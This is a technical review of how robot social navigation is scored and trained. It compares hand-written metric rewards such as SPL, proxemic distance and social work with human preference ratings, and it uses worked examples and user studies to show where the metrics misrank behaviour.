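# Metric rewards and human preference tuning in robot social navigation

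## How a robot's movement among people is scored and trained

Social navigation is a robot's movement to a goal through space it shares with people, judged by their comfort as well as by whether it arrives. The field goes back to two museum guide robots, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington in 1998. Both served thousands of tour requests. However, their navigation software treated visitors as obstacles that do not react (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021, *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*).

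In the simplest encounter, a robot and a pedestrian approach each other in a corridor with room for both to pass. Researchers use this case so often that *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) includes a standard description of it. The paper lists two conditions for success, that the robot arrives and that it hits nobody, and two marks of quality, comfort and politeness. A computer can check arrival and contact from recorded positions, but it can't check comfort in the same way because comfort is something the pedestrian feels.

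An encounter can go badly without contact. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the "reciprocal dance", in which the robot fails to predict the person's step and surprises them, and the two dodge back and forth. They also describe the "freezing robot", which stops because its predictions of where people will go next are too uncertain for its planner to find a safe path.

A robot's trajectory is its path over time, including its speeds. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that produces the trajectory by turning what the robot senses into its next movement. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical recent policy, a network that takes in the last five sweeps of a laser scanner and the position of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

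They trained it in simulation, where a half-trained policy can run into people without hurting anyone, in a space with five moving people and three fixed obstacles. The network first learned to copy an existing planner, and then they trained it with reinforcement learning. The policy acts, a formula returns a number (the reward) after each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over a run. The reinforcement learning took about seven hours on one graphics card. The simulated pedestrians could not see the robot during training, so the policy had to do all the avoiding itself, but they could see it in the tests.

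Nobody in this loop asks a person anything. The researchers wrote the reward by hand from arrival, collisions, distance to people and turning speed, which makes it a metric reward: a training reward composed of measured quantities. Mavrogiannis and colleagues give a general form of the problem that shows where the difficulty sits. The robot looks for the path $\tau$ that solves

$$\min_{\tau}\; c(\tau) + \lambda\, c^{s}(\tau, \tilde{\tau}_{\text{others}})$$

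Here $c$ is the robot's own cost, such as for time or jerky movement, $c^{s}$ is a social cost that depends on the predicted paths of other people, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The social cost is deliberately left abstract because researchers are still working out what it should include. Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid this problem, since someone still has to specify the number to optimize.

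### Three jobs for one number

Researchers can use a number such as the robot's closest distance to the pedestrian in three ways. They can use it as a training reward, which shapes what the robot learns to do, or as a benchmark score, computed after the run to compare methods. They can also use it as a stand-in for the opinions of people who met the robot. The first two uses are engineering decisions, but the third assumes that the score reflects people's comfort, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

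Papers can easily slip from measuring how a robot moves to making claims about how people feel. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020) set out to demonstrate an improvement in people's comfort. Its evidence was the average minimum distance to a human, the distance travelled, the navigation time and the number of personal-space intrusions, all measured with simulated pedestrians. The results may well be right about distance, but they can't show whether anyone would have felt more comfortable.

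The training reward and the evaluation score can also differ within a single paper. Van Der Meer and colleagues' reward deducts points when the robot comes within 0.2 m of a person, but their evaluation penalizes any distance up to 0.5 m. A robot that passes at 0.3 m is therefore penalized in the evaluation for a distance that carried no penalty in training.

### Arrival, path and time

From here on, "metric" means a number computed from a trajectory by a fixed formula. The most basic metric is success, which is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it didn't. The success rate is the average of this value over $N$ runs.

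A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as reaching the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations for robot navigation in general, recommends that the robot signal when it has finished and be within twice its own body width of the goal at that point. The distance is measured along the shortest walkable route, so that a goal behind a wall doesn't count as near. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a photorealistic simulation benchmark, accepts arrival within 1 m and allows up to four bumps against fixed obstacles but no contact with a person. For robots that follow spoken or written directions, the usual threshold is 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

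Anderson and colleagues also proposed the best-known summary score for navigation, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all runs of}\;\; s \times \frac{d_{\text{shortest}}}{\max(d_{\text{shortest}},\, d_{\text{travelled}})}$$

For each run, $s$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $d_{\text{shortest}}$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $d_{\text{travelled}}$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it succeeds in half its runs, always by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. If it succeeds in half its runs and travels twice as far as necessary, it scores 0.25.

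If the shortest path through the corridor is 10 m, a robot that keeps to it and forces the pedestrian against the wall scores 1 on SPL. One that swings out to make room and travels 10.5 m scores 0.95. A robot that stops in the middle of the corridor for half a minute and then continues also scores 1, because SPL has no term for time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) describes this last problem as a general defect, since SPL doesn't penalise pausing or turning on the spot, and the shortest path isn't always the fastest. These faults are tolerable for a robot alone in a building, but around people they can lead SPL to rank the less considerate robot higher.

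Researchers also measure how long a robot takes to reach its goal. They report this time in seconds or use it to weight success by the ratio of the best possible time to the actual time, much as SPL (success weighted by path length) does with distance. They often average the time over successful runs only, which can make a poor method look good. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests, a classic planner, the dynamic window approach, averaged 17.8 seconds, slightly faster than the 18.0 seconds of the most successful policy. But the planner ran out of time in 32% of its runs, which the average excludes.

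The collision rate is the average number of collisions per run or, in many recent papers, the share of runs that fail because of a collision. Both 2026 papers report contacts with people separately from those with objects. Francis and colleagues class even collisions with humans as a "non-social" metric, the same as collisions with walls.

### Distance, turning and social force

Most metrics of social behaviour start from distance. The minimum distance to people is the smallest gap at any moment of the run,

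$$d_{\min} = \min_{t}\,\min_{i}\,\lVert p_t - h_{i,t}\rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the robot's position at time $t$ and $h_{i,t}$ that of person $i$. To decide how small is too small, researchers borrow from the anthropologist Edward Hall, whose theory of proxemics divides the space around a person into zones. The intimate zone reaches out to 0.45 m and the personal zone to 1.2 m. Beyond them lie the social zone and then the public zone. Some evaluations report the share of time the robot spent in each of the four.

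Other metrics measure personal-space intrusions, either as time spent within a set distance of a person or as the number of times the robot comes that close. A related metric, space compliance, has been defined in opposite ways. Francis and colleagues' list of recommended metrics defines it as the share of the trajectory under the distance threshold, so a high value is bad. Van Der Meer and colleagues and Huang and colleagues define it as the share at a safe distance, so a high value is good. All three use 0.5 m as the threshold for "personal" space. That is close to the edge of Hall's intimate zone and well inside his personal one, so a robot could spend an entire run in someone's personal zone, as Hall defined it, and still have perfect personal-space compliance.

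Cumulative heading change adds up how much the robot turned, in radians:

$$\text{CHC} = \sum_{t} \lvert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rvert$$

with $\theta_t$ the direction it faces. Suppose the corridor robot veers 20 degrees to one side, turns 40 degrees back towards its line and then 20 degrees to straighten up. It has turned 80 degrees in all, or about 1.4 radians. *RESONATE* (2026), which describes a testbed for service robots, includes this metric as a measure of smoothness that "could affect" predictability and comfort. That is the right strength of claim. A wide, early swerve adds to the total just as nervous wobbling does, and a pedestrian may read the swerve as courtesy.

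Social work takes more explaining, because it rests on a theory of how people walk. In the social force model, each pedestrian moves as if under several pushes and pulls at once: a pull towards the goal, and pushes away from other people and from walls. Adding the forces gives the next movement. Many simulators use some version of the model to move their pedestrians. The metric turns it round and asks how strong the pushes were. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) gives the formula as

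$$SW = W_r + \sum_i W_{p,i}$$

$W_r$ sums the magnitudes of the social force and the obstacle force on the robot along its trajectory. $W_{p,i}$ sums the magnitude of the force the robot exerts on pedestrian $i$, for pedestrians within 5 m. Despite the name, these are totals of force magnitudes, not work in the physical sense of force times distance. Longer runs therefore tend to produce larger totals, so researchers often divide them by the duration.

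Social work has the advantage of covering the whole encounter and every person nearby, while minimum distance records only the worst moment. But its forces are hypothetical: the social force model calculates them from positions and speeds, and no instrument measures them in pedestrians. When the simulated pedestrians also follow this model, their movement and the robot's score depend on the same assumptions, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about real pedestrians.

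### Why there is no agreed set

Many other metrics exist. *HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, 2023) describes a simulator that computes 28 of them, taken from earlier benchmarks and papers. Francis and colleagues tried to organize the metrics by asking three questions about each one. They use "metric" more broadly than this text does, to include what people say.

Metrics can be classified by their source, what they measure, and the time span they cover. A metric may be hand-crafted, like all the formulas above, or learned, meaning that a model trained on human ratings produces the score. The score may also come directly from people, through a questionnaire or through sensors that record their reactions. A metric can measure social aspects, non-social aspects, or everything at once. Some metrics give a value at every time step, while others are task-wise, giving one value for the whole task. Success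 rate is non-social, hand-crafted and task-wise. A question such as "How good was the robot's navigation overall?" is all-encompassing, questionnaire-based and task-wise.

Reinforcement learning works most easily with a reward at every step, but Francis and colleagues warn that a step-wise metric makes a sound reward only if its sum over the run reflects how well the task went, which they say is generally not the case. When a robot passes a pedestrian in a corridor, half a second of crowding may decide what the pedestrian thinks of the whole encounter, yet it makes up only a few of the steps in the sum.

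They found no agreement on which metrics to use and offered several reasons. Safety alone can mean the absence of collisions, a person's feeling of being safe, or respect for social and moral values. A passer-by wants not to be disturbed, while the person waiting for a parcel wants it delivered. A hospital robot carrying an emergency drug should put reaching its destination ahead of being polite. Hardware also complicates the choice, because a formula based only on positions gives a robot no credit for being able to say "excuse me". They also looked for a convincing way to show quantitatively that one metric is better than another, but did not find one. The journal version, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2025), concludes that no single metric is best and that the choice depends on the application.

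Even a simple measure like a collision count depends on the people around the robot. Participants in the symposium behind the paper reported several cases of robots that had avoided collisions well around their development team but then collided with visitors. The team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robot's way.

Francis and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a broad set of standard metrics, state every threshold, and publish distributions as well as averages. They also recommend using hand-crafted metrics in simulation to weed out bad policies, learned metrics, where these exist, to improve the behaviour, and validated surveys of people to measure how social it is. They regard formulas as "proxies" for such surveys. Formulas are cheap and repeatable, whereas small human studies are expensive and often fail to reproduce. The guidelines came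 out of discussion among specialists, so they record informed opinion about good practice but don't test whether any particular proxy works.

### What published evaluations measure

In *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) searched one database, IEEE Xplore, for papers on social navigation from January 2020 to July 2025. They kept the 85 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Of these, 53 used metrics to compare their algorithm with other authors' algorithms, and 17 reported metrics without such a comparison. The remaining 15 gave no quantitative results on navigation performance, though some of them used human surveys instead.

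Only 46 of the 85 papers reported any social metric. Sixteen included surveys of people who were physically present with the robot, but ten of those surveys covered only the paper's own method. The other six also covered someone else's method. Cost is the likely reason so few did this, as Chhetri and colleagues remark that significant, reproducible surveys are often too expensive to run.

Papers often did not explain their choice of formula either. Of the 69 that used any metric, 36 gave no reason for their choice, and 14 said only that the metrics were popular or that others had used them. Some papers combined several metrics into a weighted average, and the reviewers judged the weights arbitrary in every case. Of the 26 papers that claimed to beat their rivals, 22 based the claim on at most two metrics or at most two competing algorithms. The review covers a single database, describes itself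 as short, and has totals that disagree slightly in places, so its exact figures are less reliable than the general picture.

This was still the case in 2026. Van Der Meer and colleagues compared their policies with seven others in simulated crossings, corridors and doorways. They measured success, timeouts, collisions, time to goal, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and space compliance (the share of the trajectory spent more than 0.5 m from everyone). Their main version succeeded in 94.2% of runs and scored 90.1% on space compliance. Three of the other policies had higher space compliance, up to 93.5%, but succeeded far less often. Van Der Meer and colleagues describe the result as a balance of high success and "superior social behaviors". They also ran the policy on two physical robots. They report no ratings from people in either setting, so their description of the behavior as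 social is based on distance and smoothness.

Huang and colleagues use much the same measures in SONG and add a comparison with robots under human control. Five operators drove with a keyboard and a first-person camera view. In the hardest episodes, they reached the goal 80% of the time, kept at least 0.5 m from the nearest pedestrian for 85.2% of steps, and had a minimum distance of 0.52 m. NoMaD, a policy trained on real-world recordings, reached the goal in only 3% of the same episodes. Yet it kept that distance for 94.4% of steps and had a minimum distance of 1.13 m, so it would rank above the human operators on distance alone. This is probably because NoMaD failed against fixed obstacles in 96% of those runs, and a stuck robot comes near fewer people. The pedestrians in SONG are avatars that follow fixed paths whatever the robot does, so there were no real pedestrians to ask whether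 they preferred to meet NoMaD or a human-operated robot.

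## What a reward built from metrics leaves out

Much of the research on training robots to move through crowds uses a very short reward. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, give it as the formula behind three well-known earlier methods:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if the robot collides} \\ -0.1 + d_t/2 & \text{otherwise, if } d_t < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise, if it reaches the goal} \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

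Here $d_t$ is the gap in metres between the robot and a person at step $t$. The penalty for closeness rises from zero at 0.2 m to 0.1 as the gap shrinks to zero, so the penalty at 0.1 m is 0.05. If the robot stays at least 0.2 m from everyone, its reward is zero at every step until it arrives.

The formula has no term for time. Reinforcement learning usually accounts for time with a discount, a factor slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the robot takes to reach it. With a discount of 0.99, the reward for arriving after $n$ steps is multiplied by $0.99^n$.

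### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two robots meet the same pedestrian in a corridor. Robot A cuts past at 0.25 m and arrives in 40 steps. Robot B slows down, gives way and arrives in 52. Neither comes within 0.2 m, so each earns only its discounted reward for arriving:

$$\text{A: } 0.99^{40} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$$

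Training adjusts the policy towards whatever earns more reward, which here means towards A's behaviour. Changing the discount factor can't make B earn more than A. With no discounting, both robots earn exactly 1, and with any discount factor below 1, A earns more.

A still scores higher than B even if it passes closer to the pedestrian. Spending one step at 0.1 m, halfway through its run, lowers A's discounted reward by about 0.04, to 0.63. A would have to spend two steps at that distance for B to score slightly higher.

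The same arithmetic applies to collision risk. Suppose A's route has some chance of hitting the pedestrian at step 20, and a collision ends the run. A's expected reward stays above B's until that chance reaches about 9%. A policy that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore take A's route even at a one-in-twelve risk of hitting someone, to save twelve steps. That trade follows from the values 1, -0.25 and 0.99, though probably nobody who uses the formula would endorse it.

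Wang and colleagues' simulations suggest that policies trained this way come close to people. They trained the three earlier methods, CADRL, SARL and RGL, on the formula and measured how much of each run the robot spent within 0.3 m of a pedestrian. The share was 14% to 29% with five pedestrians and 25% to 47% with fifteen. RGL was the fastest in every setting and also spent the most time close to people. However, the robot's field of view was only 90 degrees, narrower than in the earlier work, so it may have come close to some people because it couldn't see them.

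### Missing variables, weights, context and exploitation

The formula can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different repairs.

The reward formula leaves out variables that matter to people. Distance is the only aspect of the robot's manner that it covers, so the robot isn't penalised for braking hard a metre in front of someone. After Wang and colleagues' trial with a physical robot, one participant complained of abrupt stops, chiefly by the policy trained on this formula, and felt "a little nervous and annoyed". The formula may not be the only cause, because the researchers had set the robot to halt whenever its policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees, to protect the hardware.

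The formula also leaves out predictability. It scores each step from the gap at that step, so a robot that holds a steady line and one that weaves earn the same total if both stay at least 0.2 m from the pedestrian and arrive at the same time. The pedestrian, however, has to keep guessing where the weaving robot will go next.

The direction of approach also makes no difference to the reward. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which people walk more slowly as the space in front of them shrinks. In this model, a robot affects someone's walk by crossing close in front of them but not by passing behind. The paper's "pedestrian-friendliness" score is 10 for passing behind and otherwise equals the smallest gap in metres. This score accounts for direction, but it makes any pass behind worth as much as a ten-metre gap in front, which is hard to defend as a measure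 of comfort.

A formula with every relevant variable would still need weights to set, for example, how many seconds of delay are worth 5 cm more room for a stranger. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) show how sensitive the robot's behaviour is to one such choice. They trained SARL with several values of the "discomfort distance", the gap below which the penalty starts. At 0 m the robot often collided with people, and above 0.1 m it often became so cautious that it ran out of time. A value of 0.1 m worked well but failed when the simulated pedestrians began to move more erratically.

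A single set of weights, however well tuned, can't account for the robot's surroundings. A gap of 0.25 m is normal in a lift and startling in an empty hall, but the formula gives the same value in both places because its only inputs are contact, distance and arrival.

Reward exploitation happens when training finds behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. Wang and colleagues' example is a robot that keeps turning 180 degrees to avoid colliding with people or coming invasively close to them. This could arise because the formula doesn't penalise turning, so the robot loses only time by turning around, while a collision carries a penalty of 0.25. Wang and colleagues use the example to argue against hand-written rewards, but don't report how often the behaviour happens.

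Exploitation depends on gaps in the formula, but it also makes them more serious, because training searches for the behaviour that earns the highest reward. If rudeness saves time and carries no penalty, training will tend to produce it. A missing variable would matter less if robots behaved randomly, since some of their behaviour would be considerate.

Researchers already design simulations to prevent one such exploit. If simulated pedestrians step aside for the robot, the quickest policy is to drive straight ahead and make them move. Wang and colleagues therefore made the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians, as Van Der Meer and colleagues did in training. The robot then has no incentive to barge through, but it also can't learn how people and robots make room for each other.

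### The freezing robot problem

In the freezing robot problem, a robot stops in a crowd, or oscillates on the spot, although a person could walk through. Too much weight on safety in the reward is not the main cause, but it looks like it is, so critics of metric rewards can easily overreach when they cite the problem.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, describe how uncertain predictions lead a robot to freeze. Each pedestrian's predicted path covers a region of floor instead of a single line, and in a dense crowd these regions together block every route forward.

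Sathyamoorthy and colleagues state this precisely for people who are standing still. Let $\Omega$ be the minimum distance the planner must keep from any obstacle. If the people in view are all within $\Omega$ of the robot, and neighbours stand less than $2\Omega$ apart, no gap between them is wide enough for the robot to pass, so the planner rejects every forward speed.

Fan and colleagues report an argument from earlier research that even perfect prediction of each person's path wouldn't be enough to get a robot through a crowd. People get through because they make room for one another. A robot that treats their paths as fixed can't count on a gap opening when it moves forward, so it stays put or takes a long detour. On this argument, the planner needs a model of joint avoidance, in which the robot's movement changes what people do.

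*Frozone* provides a fairly clean test of whether the reward is at fault when a robot freezes. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues added a separate planning layer to an existing policy without changing the reward it was trained with, which favoured quick arrival and discouraged oscillation and collisions. The layer predicts where nearby pedestrians will be a moment later, draws a zone around those whose movement could trap the robot, and turns the robot away before it enters the zone. In simulation, a pedestrian walked towards the robot at 1 m/s from 3 m away and then stopped in front of it. The original policy froze in every trial without the layer and in none with it. The dynamic window approach, which does not use reinforcement learning, also froze in every trial.

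A policy can freeze even though its reward discourages freezing, and a change outside the reward can fix this, at least in a scripted encounter with one person. The benefit was less consistent in crowds. The layer raised the success rate from 10% to 60% in a corridor with 15 pedestrians, but the rate stayed at 60% in one test with five pedestrians moving at random. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say their method can't eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

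The reward can still contribute to freezing. The standard formula gives zero to a robot that never moves. Under the worked example's assumptions, setting off and arriving in 52 steps is worth more than staying still unless the chance of a collision exceeds about 74%, so this formula gives a robot little reason to freeze. Heavier penalties for getting close to people can make the robot too cautious, as the timeouts in Pohland and colleagues' experiment show. Better predictions of where people will walk may not fix this, because the caution comes from the reward itself.

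### Better terms written by hand

Researchers who write rewards by hand can respond to most of these complaints by adding the missing terms. Anyone can read the formula and see what it penalises, and it needs no data from human raters. Three recent extensions show how far this approach can go.

Pohland and colleagues made the discomfort distance depend on the pedestrian. In their simulator, most of a pedestrian's movement comes from ORCA, a standard method for moving simulated agents without collisions, and the rest is random. A number $\rho$ sets the random share. A small network estimates $\rho$ for each person from how they have moved so far, and the penalty for closeness begins at

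$$d_{\text{disc}} = \rho + 0.2 \ \text{metres}$$

A pedestrian who walks exactly as ORCA would predict gets 0.2 m, and one with $\rho = 0.5$ gets 0.7 m. The researchers tested the result in 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed a mixture of three movement models. Collisions fell 82%, from 153 with the original SARL to 28. The robot spent 10.8% of the time in people's personal space, down from 17.0%, and travel times hardly changed.

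The new reward accounts for only part of the improvement, because Pohland and colleagues made three changes, each added to the last. Training among erratic pedestrians alone cut collisions to 39. Giving the network the estimate of $\rho$ as well, with the old reward, raised them to 84. Adding the new reward term then lowered them to 28. The term clearly helped the policy use the estimate, but training among erratic pedestrians had achieved most of the overall reduction without it.

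"Unpredictable" also has a narrow meaning here, a departure from the movement model used in training. People who stand still count as unpredictable because ORCA pedestrians are always walking. On a physical robot, the policy kept further away from people who stood or stopped. This caution is sensible, but the term concerns how well the robot can predict the person, and a pedestrian may be uneasy because they can't predict the robot. Pohland and colleagues add that extra distance is less effective in tight spaces, where there is no room to keep it, and suggest that changing speed might work better.

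Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *EmoBipedNav*, made the distance depend on emotion instead. Their two-legged robot, Digit, loses 0.1 in reward for each walking step on which it is within 0.2 m of a person who looks happy, 0.35 m of one who looks neutral, or 0.5 m of one who looks angry, sad, fearful or surprised. They compared this with training on a single distance for everyone, and ran 500 simulated tests of each version. The table gives the number of walking steps on which the robot came within the emotion-dependent distances, which the tests applied to all three versions.

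| Distance used in training | Success rate | Static obstacles | Happy people | Neutral people | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m for everyone | 95.0% | 51 | 50 | 181 | 1,352 |
| 0.5 m for everyone | 93.8% | 395 | 81 | 138 | 1,167 |
| Set by emotion | 94.0% | 213 | 56 | 166 | 1,198 |

Adding an emotion term to the reward shifted the robot to a different compromise without helping everyone. Compared with a uniform 0.2 m zone, the emotion-aware reward reduced intrusions on people with negative emotions by about 11%. Intrusions on happy people rose slightly and those on static obstacles roughly quadrupled, probably because wider zones around some people left less free floor. A uniform 0.5 m zone did even better for people with neutral or negative emotions, but worse for happy people and obstacles.

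When Zhu and colleagues raised the penalty for entering a discomfort zone from 0.1 to 0.6, the robot intruded less but took longer. They say that the best weights are hard to identify because the reward terms interact, that they tuned the reward by trial, and that the combination they chose is "suboptimal".

The psychology behind the distances is also open to question. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the experiments, people keep further away from someone who looks angry or sad than from someone who looks happy. This doesn't establish how much room an angry person wants from a robot, which is what the reward needs. A practical limitation is that the robot infers emotion from faces, so it treats anyone facing away from its camera as neutral.

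The most elaborate of the three rewards dates from July 2026. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, reward the robot for yielding, meaning that it stops and waits when someone is close in front of it. The term applies when a pedestrian is within 1.5 m of the robot and inside a 90-degree sector ahead:

$$r_{\text{yield}} = \begin{cases} 0.1\,u & \text{if } v \le 0.1 \text{ m/s} \\ -0.1\,u\,v & \text{if } v > 0.1 \text{ m/s} \end{cases} \qquad\quad u = \frac{1.5 - d}{1.5}$$

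Here $v$ is the robot's speed and $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in the sector. With someone 0.75 m ahead, a stationary robot gains 0.05 per step and one moving at 1 m/s loses 0.05.

Other parts of the reward address some of the earlier criticisms. One term penalises abrupt changes in turning, and the penalty for closeness grows with the robot's speed. The reward also roughly accounts for blame. The penalty is 50 for driving into a person ahead but 3.5 for contact the robot could not reasonably have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into it while it is stationary.

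Vaglio and colleagues' main policy reached its goal in 95.1% of simulated tests, the highest rate among the methods they compared. It yielded on 32.4% of the steps where it should have. The dynamic window approach yielded on 64.5%, but it ran out of time in 20.1% of its runs, against 0.7% for the main policy. The researchers point out that a planner that freezes near people gets credit for yielding without being polite. Their metric therefore has the same kind of loophole that training can exploit in a reward.

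The reward has that loophole too, at least on paper. Each step carries a penalty of 0.02, so a robot that stands still with someone 0.75 m in front of it gains a net 0.03 per step for as long as the person stays. The low timeout rate suggests that the main policy didn't learn to loiter, and the penalty for running out of time would discourage loitering. But such loopholes get harder to find in advance as terms are added, and this reward has seven terms that apply at each step and five for the ways a run can end.

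The yielding term also didn't reliably produce yielding. When Vaglio and colleagues trained the same network with two other learning algorithms, it yielded on 14.8% and 5.2% of the relevant steps. They didn't train a version without the term, so its effect remains unknown. They chose the weights in preliminary training runs to keep the terms at comparable magnitudes. That is a reasonable way to make training work, but the resulting weights don't reflect how much pedestrians care about what each term measures.

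Pohland and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Vaglio and colleagues all ran their extensions on physical robots among people, but none of them reports asking those people for ratings. Fewer collisions are an improvement whether or not people are surveyed, but claims about comfort need people's ratings. The researchers instead judged policies trained with one set of formulas by using another set. Wang and colleagues respond differently to the limits of the standard reward, by training a reward model on people's choices between segments of robot movement.

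A reward's formula can be enough to prove that the reward can rank two behaviours wrongly. Robots A and B are an example if B behaved better, but that is an assumption, since a pedestrian in a hurry might prefer the robot that gets out of the way sooner. The formula can't show how often the ranking is wrong, because that depends on which encounters robots have and what the people in them think. A reward might match people's judgements of most ordinary trajectories and still be a poor guide for training if the disagreements are concentrated among the trajectories that score highest.

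## Studies that set metric scores beside human ratings

To measure how often a metric misranks behaviour, researchers have to score the same trajectories twice, once with the formula and once by asking people. Two studies do this in detail. In the first, 70 people rated 24 runs of a physical robot. In the second, 22 people rated more than 4,000 trajectories, most of them simulated. Most single metrics correlate weakly with the ratings in both studies, but the results for distance to people seem to conflict.

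### Twenty-four runs in a small room

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot through eight scenarios in a 4 by 5 m laboratory space. The robot passed someone head-on in a corridor, overtook someone, crossed the paths of two or three people in different arrangements, and made a blind turn into a narrow passage. One scenario mixed standing and walking people, and in another a "curious person" followed the robot and blocked its way. The researchers ran each scenario three times with different controller settings, and expected the robot to be least considerate in the first run and most considerate in the third.

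Cameras tracked everyone's position, and the researchers computed eleven metrics from the tracks: time to goal, path length, cumulative heading change, average speed, social work (in total and per second), average distance to the nearest person, and the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones.

The 70 raters, from Italy, Spain and France, watched top-down animations of the runs. They rated each run on a five-point scale for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and "avoidance foresight", meaning whether the robot adjusted its path early enough. An animation shows gaps and speeds clearly but can't convey what it is like to share a room with the robot. The ratings still differed significantly between the three runs of every scenario, so there were differences for a metric to match.

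The researchers first asked whether the metrics and the ratings sort the runs into the same groups. They used k-means clustering, which puts runs with similar numbers together, once on the eleven metrics and once on the four ratings. To compare the two groupings they used the adjusted Rand index. It considers every pair of runs (24 runs make 276 pairs) and counts the pairs on which the groupings agree, either because both put the two runs together or because both keep them apart. Call the share of agreeing pairs $R$. Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs by luck, so the index corrects for the share expected by chance:

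$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - R_{\text{chance}}}{1 - R_{\text{chance}}}$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With two groups, the grouping by all eleven metrics scored -0.04 against the grouping by ratings, no better than chance. If the ratings split the runs into two groups of 12, an index of -0.04 would mean that the metrics put about 11 runs in the wrong group, when the most possible is 12.

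Part of this failure may come from how the researchers scaled the numbers. For each metric, they gave the best of a scenario's three runs a score of 1 and scaled the other two down, but they simply divided the ratings by 5. The metric scores therefore show which run was best within its scenario, while the ratings also reflect how well the robot did in that scenario overall. If raters disliked all three runs of the narrow turn, the best of them would still have a perfect metric score. This could lower the agreement even for a metric that ranked the runs in every scenario correctly.

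### The best of 2,047 subsets

The researchers repeated the clustering with each of the $2^{11} - 1 = 2{,}047$ possible subsets of the eleven metrics. The best subset, which scored 0.54, consisted of average speed, social work per second, time in the intimate zone, time in the personal zone and average distance to the nearest person. The next two scored 0.42 and the fourth 0.31. If the ratings again split the runs 12 and 12, a score of 0.54 means that only three runs were in the wrong cluster.

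The highest of 2,047 scores will look like a good match even if the metrics have little to do with the ratings. If a coin toss assigned each of the 24 runs to one of two groups, the chance of getting within three runs of a given 12-12 split would be about 1 in 3,600. With 2,047 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets that close would be about 43%.

This calculation overstates the role of luck because the real subsets share most of their metrics, so they amount to far fewer independent attempts. Still, 24 runs are too few to rule luck out. The usual safeguard is to choose the subset using some scenarios and test it on the others, but the researchers report no such test. They acknowledge the small sample and offer the method as a preliminary screen, while surveys of people remain the standard for final validation.

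Their other analysis of the subsets is less exposed to this problem. For each metric, they added up the index over all 1,024 subsets that contain it, so one subset that scored well by chance can't determine the total. The metrics with the highest totals were time in the intimate zone, average distance to the nearest person, time in the personal zone, average speed and time to goal.

The researchers also compared each metric on its own with each rated quality, using rank correlations, which compare only how two sets of numbers order the runs. The distance metrics tracked unobtrusiveness, friendliness and avoidance foresight, while average speed tracked only avoidance foresight. No metric captured smoothness well. Only time to goal passed the researchers' thresholds for it, although cumulative heading change was the more obvious candidate. They compared 44 pairs of metric and quality, and about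 two of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. An isolated match, such as the one between time to goal and smoothness, therefore deserves less trust than the distance results, which recur across three qualities.

Path length and social work individually matched human ratings poorly. The path length result may be due to the 4 by 5 m room, where paths between fixed points can't differ much in length. Trepella and colleagues describe social work as too noisy to measure social quality reliably. Yet the best subset of metrics includes social work per second, and one of the two subsets that tied for second includes path length. These metrics may be useful in combination with others, or the search may have included them by chance.

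### A metric learned from ratings

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, used ratings to build a new metric as well as to test existing ones. They collected 4,427 trajectories, 182 from physical robots and the rest from simulators, in rooms 6 to 10 m on a side. They then made further versions by removing some or all of the walls, which brought the total to 7,472.

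Raters watched a top-down video with a short description of the robot's task and gave a rating on a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). The survey software generated the descriptions at random, so the same movement could be part of an urgent errand for one rater and a routine errand for another.

The 49 participants scored 6,481 trajectories, and the researchers then checked how consistent the ratings were. Each survey contained 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. Fifteen people didn't answer them all, which left 34. For these, the researchers measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They removed raters who scored below 0.1 for agreement with their own earlier answers or below 0.2 for agreement with the group's average. Eight people failed the first check and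 six the second, and two must have failed both, since 22 raters remained. The final dataset has 4,402 scored trajectories.

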